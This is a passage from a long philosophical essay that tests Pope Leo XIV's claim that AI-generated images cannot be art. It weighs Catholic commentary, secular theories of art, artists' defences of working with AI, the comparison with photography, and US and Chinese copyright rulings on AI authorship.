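Leo's condition that art be authentic excludes some human work, such as a portrait that a bored painter finishes only for the fee. If the spark separates art from machine output, the portrait seems to belong with the machine output, and the division is no longer between humans and machines.

The best reply is that only something capable of being authentic can be inauthentic. A man who says "I love you" without meaning it is insincere, but a parrot that repeats the words is not, because it cannot mean them. Similarly, the bored painter could have looked harder at the sitter, but the generator could not. Calis made a related point about moral growth, writing that people who never achieve it "at least have the capability".

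This reply requires changing the fifth step to say that something is art because it came from someone *able* to search for truth, whether or not that person did so while making the work. That position is coherent and keeps the difference between humans and machines, but it makes the difference less important in everyday cases. A hotel choosing between a lifeless painting and a lifeless generated print would know that they are different kinds of thing, but not why it should prefer the painting. The spark would then identify good art, and Leo would need something else, presumably the human maker, to identify art in general.

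### Technology as a share in creation

The encyclical itself raises another difficulty. In paragraph 111, Leo wrote that technological innovation can share in divine creation, and he compared software developers to the creators of artistic and literary works because both must consider the values their work conveys. Three days before the encyclical's release, he told a conference on communications that he hoped for renewed trust in technology as a fruit of human genius "in harmony with God's creative design" (Leo XIV, 2026, in *Audience with participants in the International Conference "Preserving Human Voices and Faces"*). If building an image generator shares in God's creativity, perhaps the images it produces do too.

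A defender of Leo can answer that he compared developers, not their software, with artists. The people who design a generator share in creation by making something. It does not follow that the generator does too, just as building a piano is creative but does not make the piano a composer. This is the most natural reading of paragraph 111, and it is consistent with paragraph 99.

The reply has a consequence that Leo did not discuss, which is that generated pictures have human sources. A piano carries its builder's decisions into every piece played on it, and a generator carries far more of its developers' decisions into each picture. Spadaro, commenting on paragraph 111, called computer code a creation and wrote that every technical choice has a vision of the human being behind it. The person who asked for the picture and the artists whose work was used in training also contribute to it. Leo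 can still say that the machine itself contributes no experience, but he would need a further argument to show that all these people are too remote from the picture to count as its makers. The reply therefore works better against the idea that the machine is an artist than against the idea that a person can make art with one.

### How Catholic writers have used the argument

Spadaro went further than Leo while staying close to the encyclical. A Jesuit, he is undersecretary of the Vatican department that hosted the October meeting, so his essay, published that summer, may be a guide to the thinking around the speech. He wrote that a work of art carries within it "a biography, a desire, a wound", and that a machine has no wounds. He accepted that a machine's screenplay might be faultless and even moving, and might one day win an Oscar, but he argued that the machine could not answer to anyone,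 or risk or lose anything. He also did not want artists simply to refuse AI, and wrote with interest about the Italian artist Michelangelo Pistoletto, who thinks technology and nature belong in a responsible synthesis.

Calis noticed that paragraph 99 is hard to use against machines because artists, too, rarely understand their own work fully. He answered that an artist has the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective Leo described, and can find meaning in the search itself and grow through it. This is a better use of the paragraph than stressing understanding alone. Maritain held that artists cannot put their deepest intuitions into concepts, so a strict test of understanding would exclude many of the artists Catholics most admire.

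Others have relied on older teaching. National Catholic Register's *AI 'Art' Has No Heart* cites the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its doctrine, which describes art as a "distinctively human form of expression". The Catechism has more authority than a papal speech, but it dates from 1992, and the passage contrasts humans with other living creatures. It gives Catholics a reason to expect Leo's conclusion, but it doesn't address AI-generated images.

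The most practical disagreement is about parishes, which increasingly use AI to make promotional flyers, as Maraist (2026) reported in *Experts see promise in AI as tool for parish flyers, promotions*. Mim Scholle, a parish volunteer in Northern Virginia, noticed that a woman pictured in an advertisement for a women's group had a cluster of hands in her lap (Maraist). A better generator would fix that aesthetic fault. Canta (2026), in *The Catholic case against A.I. art*, published in the Jesuit magazine America four weeks after Leo's speech, accepted that AI art may be useful to parishes or publications on a budget, but argued that something is lost when it replaces human creativity. Hunter (2026) had taken a firmer position in June in *AI has no place in the parish bulletin*, using the encyclical as a guide for parishes. In August, in *AI art risks destroying our imaginations* (2026), he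 argued that people lose a significant part of who they are if they lose the human connection to their stories, songs and pictures.

Leo's claim does not settle this dispute, because a flyer for a pancake breakfast does not have to be art. The stronger objection is that generated flyers are unfair to artists, which would apply even if the images were art. This objection predates Leo's pontificate. National Catholic Reporter's *AI-generated religious imagery prioritizes novelty over God's commandments* accused Catholics who use such images in bulletins and on book covers of taking from living religious artists instead of supporting them.

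An altarpiece is a harder case than a flyer, because Catholics expect sacred art to do what Leo says only authentic art does. An essay in Crisis Magazine, also from before Leo's election, argued that using AI to produce sacred art is sacrilegious, meaning it treats something holy unworthily. The essay presented this as a thought experiment that began from a gut feeling, and it went much further than Leo has.

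Catholic institutions are also divided over AI in general. Some, along with publications, writers and media producers, have signed Catholic Culture's *Pledge Against AI Catholic Content and Text (PAACCT)*. The Napa Institute, a Catholic organisation in the United States, recommended instead that experts advise parishes on using AI properly, and that developers build Catholic AI systems that do not pretend to be human (*A Response To NCR's "The Rise of the Catholic Anti-AI Movement"*).

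## The secular case that a work's origin is part of what it is

Leo's argument depends most on the premise that who made a work, how and why are part of what the work is, but he never defended it. Several secular philosophers have defended this premise, the origin view. Most of them were thinking about forgeries, blank canvases and Picasso rather than AI. They all published before October 2026, so none of them was replying to Leo. They disagree about which facts about a work's origin matter most, and therefore about whether a generated picture can be art.

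### Danto's identical red squares

The American philosopher Arthur Danto began his 1981 book *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* with an imaginary exhibition of red squares that look exactly alike. One is a painting of the Israelites crossing the Red Sea. They have already reached the far side and the Egyptians have drowned, so only the water is left. Another is "Kierkegaard's Mood", named after the philosopher who told the joke about the Red Sea painting, and another is a Moscow landscape called "Red Square". There is also a canvas that the Renaissance painter Giorgione primed in red but never painted, and an object merely covered in red paint. Spaid, in *Danto´s artworld*, counts nine squares and mentions a real case of look-alike works, the five legitimate versions of *The Death of Marat* that museums display.

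*The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* (Danto, 1974), a paper with the same title as his later book, had already set out the core of the argument with three blank objects. The first is a painting about nothing, in that it depicts the void. The second is a painting that its artist has decided is not about anything. The third is just a primed canvas, and it makes no sense to ask what it is about. Danto compared this to an arm going up. If you raise your arm for no reason, someone can still ask why you did it, but if it jerks in a spasm, the question does not arise.

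The three objects look the same, so looking at them cannot show which are artworks. Danto concluded that the difference must lie in an object's relations to other things, including what caused it. He called this an "ontological classification", and the mistake of treating a mere thing as an artwork "ontological mislocation". The word "ontological", which Leo XIV used in October, therefore does not commit anyone to a religious view.

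Blank canvases may seem too strange to prove much, but Danto also gave a richer example using *The Polish Rider*, a painting of a lone horseman that is usually attributed to Rembrandt. He imagined spinning paint and varnish in a centrifuge and letting them splat onto a canvas, where by chance they form an exact match of the painting. The splat, he wrote, is "neither deep nor searching in its own right", and it has no meaning.

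An image generator differs from the centrifuge because it produces riders after training on pictures of them and being asked for one, whereas the splat looks like a rider by luck. Two other examples in the paper are closer to the generator. An echo comes from a person's words and repeats them, but Danto held that it is not about anything. He also described a man who, like the young Achilles, grew up among women and dresses and moves as they do because he believes everyone does. Their behaviour explains his, but he is not impersonating them, because his behaviour is not *about* theirs. By the same reasoning, a generated picture can owe its whole appearance to human pictures without being about what they are about.

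### The same mourner twice

Suppose a painter comes home from her brother's funeral and paints a woman she saw there, standing apart from the family. Someone else, who needs an illustration for a website, types "a woman grieving at a graveside, oil painting" into an image generator. By coincidence, it produces the same picture, and a machine reproduces it in oil on canvas so closely that nobody can tell the two paintings apart.

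A viewer of the painted mourner can ask why her coat is over her arm. The woman may have been too upset to feel the cold, or the painter may have wanted her to look as if she might leave. The question makes sense even if the painter doesn't know the answer. The coat in the generated picture was caused by patterns that the generator picked up from other pictures, but those patterns are not anybody's reason for putting it there. The painted woman is also a particular person whom the family might recognise, while the generated picture doesn't depict anyone in particular.

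Still, the generated mourner has a subject, because someone asked for a picture of grief and got one, so it is not a mere thing like the primed canvas. The web page *Arthur Danto* quotes a summary of Danto's definition, under which a work of art must have a subject and project an attitude or point of view about it, usually through a metaphor that the audience has to complete. A one-line request supplies the subject but hardly any attitude. Danto's argument therefore distinguishes the two canvases, but less sharply than it distinguishes *The Polish Rider* from the splat, and a longer, more personal request would make the difference smaller.

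### Walton on seeing a work in the right category

Danto set aside how a work looks. Kendall Walton, another American philosopher, argued that a work's history also affects its aesthetic character. In *Categories of Art* (1970), he pointed out that people see a work as belonging to a category, take its standard features for granted, and notice the features that vary within the category. In a painting, they take the flatness for granted and notice the colours and shapes.

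Walton imagined a society that has no paintings but has an art form called "guernicas". Every guernica has the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but its surface is moulded into a relief that varies from one work to the next. If these people saw Picasso's canvas, they would take the shapes for granted and notice how flat it was. Walton guessed that they would find it "cold, stark, lifeless, or serene and restful", whereas we find it "violent, dynamic, vital, disturbing" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression*, 2020).

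He did not conclude that both reactions are equally good. Savčić (2025), in *Artworks or Aesthetic Objects?*, sets out the four considerations that he used to decide which category is correct:

- The work has many of the features that are standard for the category.
- It is better, or more rewarding, when people see it in that category.
- The artist intended or expected people to see it that way.
- The artist's society recognised the category.

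Picasso meant *Guernica* as a painting and lived among people who knew what paintings were, so the work is dynamic, and anyone who finds it lifeless is mistaken.

If Walton is right, the two mourners could differ aesthetically even though they look the same side by side. One might be stark and the other not, because the correct way of looking at each is different. Leo XIV put the ontological difference "before" the aesthetic one, as if the two were separable. For Walton, a work's history helps determine its aesthetic properties, so a difference in origin can itself produce an aesthetic difference. In *Aesthetic Properties* (2020), he restated his position that these properties depend on historical context but can still be seen and heard in the work. He mentioned in passing that someone might mistake computer-generated music for Brahms.

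The philosopher Nick Zangwill resisted Walton's conclusion. According to Savčić, he held that two abstract works that look the same are aesthetically the same, and that a flat guernica is lifeless only compared with other guernicas. But he conceded that history matters when a work represents something, because history helps to settle what it represents. The mourner is a representational picture, so even Zangwill's position leaves room for a difference between the two canvases.

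### A recent application to AI images

Savčić is one of the few philosophers to have applied Walton's four considerations directly to machine output. Her example is AICAN, a Rutgers University system trained on more than 80,000 images from five centuries of Western art. Its designers gave it the opposing goals of staying close to art in general and avoiding any established style. They described it as nearly autonomous and argued that its pictures deserve recognition as art, partly because viewers often took them for human work.

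AICAN's pictures satisfy the first two considerations, since they have many features that are standard for one category or another, and people enjoy them. Savčić argues that they fail the other two, because AICAN intends nothing and its designers built it to avoid the categories that society already recognises. In her example, someone who knows Mondrian's *Composition* pictures may see one as vivid and dense, while a newcomer finds it sparse or cold, and the expert is right. If AICAN had produced the same image, neither would be right, just as people can disagree about a cloud without anyone being mistaken. She concludes that AICAN's pictures are "aesthetic objects", like clouds and mountains, rather than artworks.

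This is close to Leo's conclusion, but Savčić says she is not making an ontological claim. She thinks people should not *classify* these pictures as artworks, because doing so would bring relativism into art criticism. Her reasoning has a weak point. Walton thought it was probably impossible to decide whether to see Giacometti's thin metal figures as emaciated people or as members of a category in which thinness is standard, yet nobody infers that they are not art. If some human works can be art without a single correct reading, lacking one does not disqualify a machine's pictures.

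AICAN is also an unusual system. The generated mourner came from a request for an oil painting, a very well-established category, and the person who typed the request expected people to see the image as an oil painting. The image arguably passes all four tests. Savčić limited her argument to AICAN images that no human artist had modified, and it doesn't automatically apply to pictures requested in a familiar style.

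### Levinson's definition by intention

Jerrold Levinson defined art by the intention behind it. *On Defining Art Historically* (Oppy 1992) quotes his 1979 definition. Something is a work of art if and only if a person with the relevant property rights over it "non-passingly" intends it for regard as a work of art, which means regard of a kind that people correctly gave earlier works of art. "Non-passingly" excludes whims. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's shorter version, a person must *seriously* intend the object for such regard.

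A picture that a generator produces and nobody looks at is not art by this definition, because the generator is not a person and intends nothing. But the definition does not require the person to have made the object. A piece of driftwood can become art if someone hangs it up for others to contemplate as they would a sculpture. If the person who requested the mourner prints it, frames it and seriously means people to look at it as they look at paintings, it becomes art too. It probably does not if that person uses it to fill a gap on a web page.

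Levinson's view therefore supports only part of Leo's claim. It makes art depend on a human mind, but it allows a person to supply the intention after a machine has made the image, so defenders of AI art can use it at least as easily as critics of AI art can. Currie (2010), in *Actual Art, Possible Art, and Art's Definition*, tried several ways of formulating Levinson's definition and argued that none of them works.

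### Dutton on forgery and achievement

Han van Meegeren was a Dutch painter who began forging Vermeers to get even with the critics who had ignored him. Dutton's 1979 article *Artistic Crimes* recounts that one authority called his *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus* "every inch a Vermeer". Van Meegeren confessed only after the war. One of his forgeries had turned up in Hermann Göring's collection, and he was on trial for selling a national treasure to the enemy. His pictures looked the same after he confessed, so it is fair to ask why the confession should change anyone's opinion of them.

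Dutton answered with an example in which Smith is thrilled by the speed and control of a new recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes*. When Jones tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and engineers sped up the tape, Smith's enthusiasm disappears. Dutton thought Smith was right, because he had been admiring a feat of playing that no one had performed. In Dutton's view every work of art, including a painting, is in this sense a performance, because it shows how someone solved problems and overcame obstacles. A forgery is wrong, he argued, because it misrepresents that achievement.

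Dutton also borrowed an example from the philosopher John Dewey, in which people admire an object as a primitive artefact and then learn that it is a product of nature. Dutton argued that they can still call it jagged or graceful, but no longer "economical" or "witty", because using those words credits someone with having made it that way. The generated mourner seems to fall between the artefact and the natural object. Its composition may be graceful, but calling it restrained would credit someone with holding back, and neither the generator nor the person who typed the request did.

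This gives a secular reason to distinguish human art from what machines produce, a task Leo XIV called urgent. A viewer who doesn't know which of the two mourners is on the wall doesn't know what there is to admire. But an honest label would remove the misrepresentation, and Dutton had nothing against technology itself. He said he would not object if record covers credited engineers for their tempo changes, and he called an engineer's achievement "different in kind from (though not necessarily inferior to)" a pianist's. Leo could adopt the words "different in kind", but "not necessarily inferior" fits less well with his remark that algorithms lack the spark of the human.

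Walton raised an awkward case in response to an early version of the article. A theist may see the Grand Canyon as God's work, but if God is all-powerful, making it was hardly an achievement. Dutton put the comment in a note and took it to show that admiration for great art involves a sense of how frail and limited human intellect and imagination are. This is close to Leo's teaching that humanity flourishes through its limitations. It is harder to reconcile with Leo's description of art as an imitation of God's work, because on Dutton's account people admire artists partly for struggling, and God never struggles.

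Dutton denied that caring about achievement is just a modern Western habit. The people of New Ireland, in the Pacific, carve elaborate objects called Malagan and discard them after one use. He thought this showed that they had a different attitude to art, but not that they lacked the concept. He held that any concept of art has to treat works as human performances. This was a claim about what the word means, and he did not support it with a survey of cultures, so someone who wants to use "art" more broadly can reject it.

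### Davies and the work as a performance

David Davies took the idea of performance further in *Art as Performance*, which he summarised in French in *Précis de Art as Performance* (Davies 2005). He argued that the work of art *is* the artist's creative activity. The canvas completes that activity and gives the viewer something to attend to, but it is not the work. He thought this explained why museums show Picasso's sketches beside *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon*, why people care that Vermeer used a camera obscura (a device that projects an image of a scene), and why an X-ray that reveals overpainting can matter to a work even when the overpainting has left no trace on the surface.

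On this view, the painted mourner and the generated one were never the same work. The first consists of what the painter did after the funeral, and the second, if it is a work at all, consists of typing a line and accepting the result. Davies counts only intentional activity as performance, so the generator contributes none. His theory gives the sharpest difference of any of these accounts, but it has the drawback of implying that nobody has ever seen a painting hanging in a gallery.

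Stecker and Dilworth (2005), in *David Davies, Art as Performance*, thought there was no need to accept this drawback. Robert Stecker compared judging art to judging cars. A fair judge considers that a sports car and a family car are built for different purposes, but still assesses the car. Similarly, a critic can consider the painter's project when judging a painting without identifying the painting with the act of painting it. John Dilworth raised a different problem. An artist might consider several ways of constructing a work and choose one, and it seems that the others would have produced the same work. This is hard to explain if the work is the activity of making it.

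Stecker's position that a work is an object with a particular history is enough to supply Leo's missing premise, so Leo does not need a theory as radical as Davies's. It also fits Leo's remarks to museum directors. He told them that an artist shapes matter and passes it on as a gift, so he evidently regards the finished object as the work.

A work's history may matter more in some cases than in others. Discussing Davies, Stecker suggested that *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* is plausibly tied to the artistic world that produced it, while a "naïve" painting for tourists is much more loosely tied to its circumstances (Stecker and Dilworth). A stock illustration of a mourner may be more like the tourist painting. If so, whether a human or a machine made it would matter less to what it is than it would for an altarpiece.

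### Choices and agency

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the best-known secular argument against AI art in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, an August 2024 essay in The New Yorker. He described art as the result of a great many choices. He suggested that a ten-thousand-word short story involves roughly ten thousand choices, while someone who types a hundred-word prompt has made about a hundred. The program has to fill in the rest, which it can do by averaging other people's choices or imitating someone's style. The request for the mourner was eight words long, whereas the painter chose every edge and shadow, even if she made most of those choices without thinking.

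Counting choices, however, distinguishes art from AI-generated images only by degree. Chiang accepted this, and wrote that someone who could control an image in fine detail through tens of thousands of words of instructions would deserve to be called an artist. He also discussed the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images to arrive at an exhibition of twenty. Artists who work with AI have built on Chiang's concession. Counting choices also works poorly for some human art. Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain* (1917), a urinal he presented as art, required very few.

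Chiang also pointed out that a language model can produce the sentence "I'm happy to see you" without being happy or wanting to tell anyone anything. This argument depends on whether anybody means something by the words, so it would apply even to a machine that made a million selections.

Philosophers of creativity have a more general version of this idea. Berys Gaut, in *The Philosophy of Creativity* (2010), held that being creative requires not only producing new and valuable things but also some purpose, understanding and judgement, and an ability to evaluate what one is doing. Elliot Paul and Dustin Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity* (2018), argued that even a product counts as creative only if the right kind of process produced it. A snowflake can be new and beautiful, but we don't call the cloud that produced it creative. On this origin view, a machine's pictures alone cannot establish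 that the machine is creative.

Lack of creativity is not enough to exclude machine output from art, because plenty of art is unoriginal, including competent portraits and the thousandth painting of the same harbour. But these pictures have a maker who was trying to do something. The secular theories can therefore count a bored painter's commissioned portrait as art, because it is about its sitter and the painter meant it to be. A defender of Leo who adopted this approach could distinguish the portrait from a generator's output by the painter's ordinary intentions, and would no longer need to trace all art to a restless search for truth.

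### Whether a future machine could qualify

These theories rest on intention, understanding or agency, so most of them exclude today's image generators for reasons that might not apply to every machine. Savčić summarises a 2023 argument by Dorothea Winter that artistic creativity requires freedom, which nobody can attribute to AI systems "under current technological conditions". If engineers built a system that set itself problems, understood what it was doing and could mean something by a picture, Danto would have no obvious reason to treat its work as a mere thing. For that work to be art under Levinson's definition, the system would have to count as a person with rights over its output. Dutton wrote specifically of *human* achievement, but his reasons concern limits and the possibility of failure, which a machine could also have.

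Some secular arguments are less open to this. Amy Kind, whom Savčić also cites, treats imagination as a distinctively human ability. But such an argument needs to show that machines could never have it, and whether they could is a question about minds rather than art.

On its own, the secular argument makes the difference between art and machine output depend on what machines are like at the time. Leo's distinction does not seem to depend on this, since he has denied that any computational system can create a conscience.

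## The case that the person using the machine is the artist

One defence of AI art is that the person using the machine is the artist. This defence doesn't require machines to have intentions, now or in the future, so nobody needs to ask whether an image generator means anything by its pictures, just as nobody asks that about a paintbrush. Leo's contrast between art and machine output leaves out the person who chooses, directs, rejects and revises.

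### Yavuz's open letter

The most direct reply to Leo from an artist who works with AI is Sarp Kerem Yavuz's *An open letter to Pope Leo XIV in defence of AI-generated art*, which The Art Newspaper published on 27 October 2026. Yavuz is a French-Turkish artist, writer and curator who directs the artistic programme of the Contemporary Istanbul Foundation and writes a monthly column on art and technology for the paper. He studied in Ohio and in Chicago, where Leo was born, and addressed the pope as a fellow Midwesterner.

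His main complaint was that Leo had set up a false dichotomy between human artists and artists who use AI. Drawing that contrast without acknowledging what creating with AI involves, he wrote, is as reductive as dismissing Christianity over Leviticus 20:13, a verse that prescribes death for sex between men. He placed AI at the end of a long line of tools that began with the brush. He added that artists often use AI to expose its biases and limits, though he did not think a generated picture had to do this to count as art. He also thought artists were well placed to hold the technology publicly accountable. Leo would probably agree on this point, since his January message listed artists among the groups that should help shape the governance of AI, as Schrader reported.

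Yavuz gave two examples of artists who repurposed a technology. Richard Mosse photographed guerrilla fighters in eastern Congo on infrared film that the US military had developed in the 1940s to detect camouflage. The film turns the green plants around the fighters magenta. Jon Rafman made a body of work entirely from screenshots of Google Street View, whose cameras photograph streets automatically for mapping. Yavuz suggested that on Leo's reasoning, Rafman's pictures might also be "ontologically lacking".

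The Mosse example is evidence against the view that a technology with a bad history cannot produce good art, but Leo did not claim that. Mosse also stood in front of the fighters and framed them himself. Rafman is a harder case for Leo, because he only chose images from Street View and added nothing to them. Leo can point out that Street View records real streets and does not calculate pictures from other people's images. But his claim depends most on generated pictures being produced by something that experiences nothing, and an automatic camera experiences nothing either. If Rafman's choosing supplies what the camera lacks, it is hard to see why choosing could never do the same for generated pictures.

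Still, nobody would credit Rafman with the perspective or the light in his screenshots. He made a work of art out of pictures that he did not make. Defenders of AI art sometimes confuse the two, but showing that someone made a work of art does not show that they made the pictures in it.

In his last argument, about labour and intention, Yavuz accepted that AI tools can generate images without purpose or craft, but said the same of a digital camera on autofocus. "We choose to what degree we control our tools", he wrote, adding that plenty of people use AI thoughtfully and even masterfully. His case for AI art therefore depends on what the person does. It also leaves part of Leo's claim unchallenged, because Yavuz did not dispute that some generated pictures have no artistic intention behind them.

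### How Yavuz works

Yavuz began using Midjourney, a commercial image generator, in 2022 for a series that imagines gay couples and drag queens in a present-day Ottoman Empire. In a statement on the series, PhMuseum's *Polaroids from the Ottoman Empire*, he described putting his imagination and his knowledge of photography into words for a machine that "knows how to emulate both but understands neither". Leo described AI systems in almost the same way in *Magnifica Humanitas*, but he and Yavuz disagree about whether those limits matter when an artist uses the machine.

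In Cultbytes' 2023 article *Sarp Kerem Yavuz’s AI Polaroids from the Ottoman Empire*, Yavuz said that he asks Midjourney for the look of a particular lens or film director, then may spend hours telling it to change one thing. He sometimes edits the result and sometimes gives up on it. He prints the pictures as Polaroids because people trust Polaroids as documents, although the format was invented after the empire collapsed. For a later series, he went to Vienna and exposed generated pictures onto expired 20-by-24-inch film, using one of only eight cameras of that format in the world, according to Verse's *Under the Sultan’s Eye*.

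Much of his effort goes into overcoming the generator's biases. When he asked for two handsome men, he usually got two white men, and when he asked for two gay men, he got men covered in rainbows. Midjourney also tends to treat queer art as pornography, he said in Arcual's *What's On Your Mind* (2024), and he needed three years to learn "how not to ask for things directly".

His reasons for persisting are personal. He came out at thirteen to a father who did not accept it and was mostly absent afterwards, and Cultbytes mentions death threats among the difficulties he has faced. His Polaroids therefore seem to meet Antonio Spadaro's standard that a work of art carries a biography, a desire and a wound.

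Yavuz also conceded to Cultbytes, though not in his letter to Leo, that AI gives him "a lesser degree of control" than a staged shoot and that working with it is more like street photography. He added that whatever dominates the web shapes what these systems can produce. This is close to Leo's warning about homogenization. It is also a problem for the comparison with a brush, because a brush does not make a painter more likely to paint white men.

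### Three ways to make one picture

Suppose an illustrator wants a picture of the village where her grandfather was born, which now lies under a reservoir. She could type "a drowned village, church tower above the water" and keep the first result.

She could instead spend six weeks on it. She generates hundreds of versions and rejects nearly all of them because the light is too pretty. She combines parts of three, shrinks the tower, and repaints the water by hand, since the generator keeps making it blue and the real reservoir is brown.

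Or she could build a system around the nine hundred charcoal drawings she has made of the place over ten years, and give it a new sketch to complete each time.

Leo's description fits the one-line version almost exactly. A machine calculated the picture from other people's images, and she contributed a subject. She could still make it art by Jerrold Levinson's definition, but only in the way that someone can make a piece of driftwood art by hanging it up.

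After the six weeks, Leo's claim no longer covers the whole picture. His argument implies that the machine does no searching of its own, but this picture came from her search. Arthur Danto's point that we can ask why someone did something helps show how far her part extends. She can explain why the water is brown, but if asked why the tower has four windows, she may only be able to say that she saw four and didn't mind. Ted Chiang allowed for a case like this in his remarks on Bennett Miller's exhibition. Leo's distinction doesn't account for a picture that is only partly a person's work.

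The system built on her drawings looks furthest from Leo's description, because the images it learned from were not "created by others". That is completely true only if it learned from nothing else, but artists usually start with a generator trained on millions of pictures and then adjust it with their own. Some, including Anna Ridler and Harold Cohen, have gone further. For *The Call*, a 2024 exhibition at the Serpentine gallery in London, the musicians Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst recorded choirs around Britain to train their models, and treated gathering the recordings as part of the art.

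But owning the training pictures does not show who decided what is in the new one. If the illustrator left her system running overnight and printed whatever it produced, she would have decided less about that picture than about the one she spent six weeks prompting and repainting. Her sketch probably matters more than her archive, because it determines where things go. Leo, too, would have more reason to care how much of her judgement went into the picture than whose drawings the system learned from.

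His claim therefore stops applying at some point during the six weeks, though no particular prompt marks it. Two things can differ without a sharp boundary between them, as day and night do. But because the boundary is blurred, a viewer cannot tell from a "made with AI" label which side a picture is on.

### The comparison with photography

Defenders of AI art often recall that critics once dismissed photography, which became an art anyway. Reviewing the Paris Salon of 1859, the French poet Charles Baudelaire called photography a refuge for failed painters and art's deadliest enemy. He accepted that it could serve the sciences and the arts, as printing and shorthand serve literature, but he wanted it kept away from anything whose value depends on "the addition of something of a man's soul", a phrase that could almost be Leo's.

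Baudelaire's reason was different from Leo's, however. He was attacking the public's belief that art is the exact copying of nature, and he thought the camera copied too faithfully to leave room for imagination. An image generator can produce pictures of things that never existed, but Leo objects that nobody imagined them. Image generators work differently from cameras, so the critics' mistake about photography doesn't show that Leo is wrong.

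Defenders cite *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, an 1884 US Supreme Court decision, as legal precedent. Napoleon Sarony, a New York photographer, had sued a lithographic company for selling copies of his portrait of Oscar Wilde. The company argued that a photograph has no author because it only mechanically reproduces whatever is in front of the lens. The court sided with Sarony, noting that he had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

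The court expressly left open whether an ordinary photograph, taken without such care, would have an author, though later American courts were much more willing to recognize authorship in snapshots. The decision therefore does not establish that operating a machine makes someone an author. It supports the illustrator who spent six weeks on her reservoir image far better than the one who typed a single line and stopped.

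The comparison breaks down over who determines the details. A photographer doesn't decide the shape of every leaf on a tree, but can look at the tree, walk around it and come back in better light. The leaves in a generated picture come from patterns in the training pictures, and the user first sees them when the machine has finished. Sarony could study Wilde's face before he exposed the plate. Photographers do sometimes take pictures without seeing the results. The street photographer Garry Winogrand left some 2,500 rolls of film undeveloped when he died in 1984, but he had still been on the street, deciding where to point the camera. Yavuz's comparison with street photography works for chance and for choosing among results, but less well for looking at the subject.

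Nobody in Yavuz's Ottoman Polaroids ever existed, another difference that matters to theorists of photography. The paper *Cruising Through a Queer Ottoman* discusses the series in light of André Bazin, a French critic who held that a photograph owes its existence to the thing it shows. Yavuz nevertheless told PhMuseum that Midjourney's images "should be considered photography". Boris Eldagsen, a German photographer who also works with AI, disagrees. He won a prize at the 2023 Sony World Photography Awards with a generated picture but turned the prize down, arguing that such images and photographs should not compete. Eldagsen's position is easier to defend, since a generated picture can be art without being a photograph.

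### What copyright law makes of it

Courts and copyright officials have already worked through cases much like the illustrator's, because copyright law requires them to identify a picture's author. They are deciding who owns certain rights, not what art is, and they protect dull holiday snaps as readily as masterpieces.

The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture generated by a system he calls the Creativity Machine, and named the machine as its author. He neither prompted the system nor altered the picture, according to an article on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025 because the Copyright Act requires a human author. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear his appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim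 for artwork copyright*, 2026). Thaler had also argued that he was the author himself because he built and used the machine, but the appeals judges did not rule on this because he raised it too late. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) accordingly treats it as settled that an AI system cannot be an author, but treats the amount of protection a person can get for a work generated with one as unsettled.

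The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) had already concluded that, with the tools then generally available, prompts alone do not give the user enough control to be the author of the result. One of its examples was a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday paper and smoking a pipe. The prompt specified these details, but the generator determined the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper.

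Some people compared prompting to the work of Jackson Pollock, who could not predict every splash of paint. The U.S. Copyright Office replied that control matters, not predictability. Pollock chose the colours and the number of layers, and placed the paint with movements of his own body.

Under the same report, people can own what they put into a picture, including a drawing that remains visible in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova gave a generator a hand-drawn picture, and the Office registered the result, *Rose Enigma*, but only for the human drawing still visible in it. The illustrator's charcoal sketch would presumably get the same treatment.

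Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won first place for digital art at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He made it with Midjourney, then revised it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, he applied to register the copyright without mentioning AI, but the Copyright Office already knew of the picture and asked him to exclude the parts that Midjourney had generated. He refused and later sued. He argued that AI is no different from a camera, citing his more than 600 prompts and the *Burrow-Giles* decision, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren’t Enough*.

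In January 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argued that Allen had supplied ideas and picked a favourite from the results, and that neither made him the author of Midjourney's picture, however hard he had worked. He had added some creative work in Photoshop, and could probably have registered that if he had agreed to leave out the rest. The government also denied being hostile to the technology and pointed to thousands of registrations for works made with AI. On 7 July, Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reported that Allen was still asking the court in Colorado to overturn the refusal. No ruling seems to have followed by early December.

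If the U.S. Copyright Office is right, Yavuz's argument from labour does not help an artist who wants to own a generated picture, because hours of prompting show that the artist is serious, but not that they determined the lines and colours. Allen's side can fairly ask why a tourist who presses a shutter once should have a stronger claim. The Office's reasoning about control suggests it is because the tourist chooses the angle and the moment directly, while Allen wrote prompts and waited to see what the machine produced.

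In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court took a more generous view, ruling for a man named Li, who had used the generator Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman. A blogger had copied the portrait to illustrate a poem. The judges agreed that an AI system cannot be an author, but they held that Li was the author because he had chosen and ordered the prompts, set the parameters and kept adjusting until he had the picture he wanted. Another Chinese court, in Zhangjiagang, later refused to protect generated pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs because it found too little original human contribution.

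The Beijing judges treated a user's choices as shaping the entire picture, whereas the American officials separate what the person did from what the machine did. Neither approach disqualifies a work merely because its maker used AI. The American approach is closer to Leo's view because it gives the user no credit for what the machine calculated, but it applies his distinction to parts of a single picture, while Leo was distinguishing art from AI-generated images.

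### When the tool supplies most of the picture

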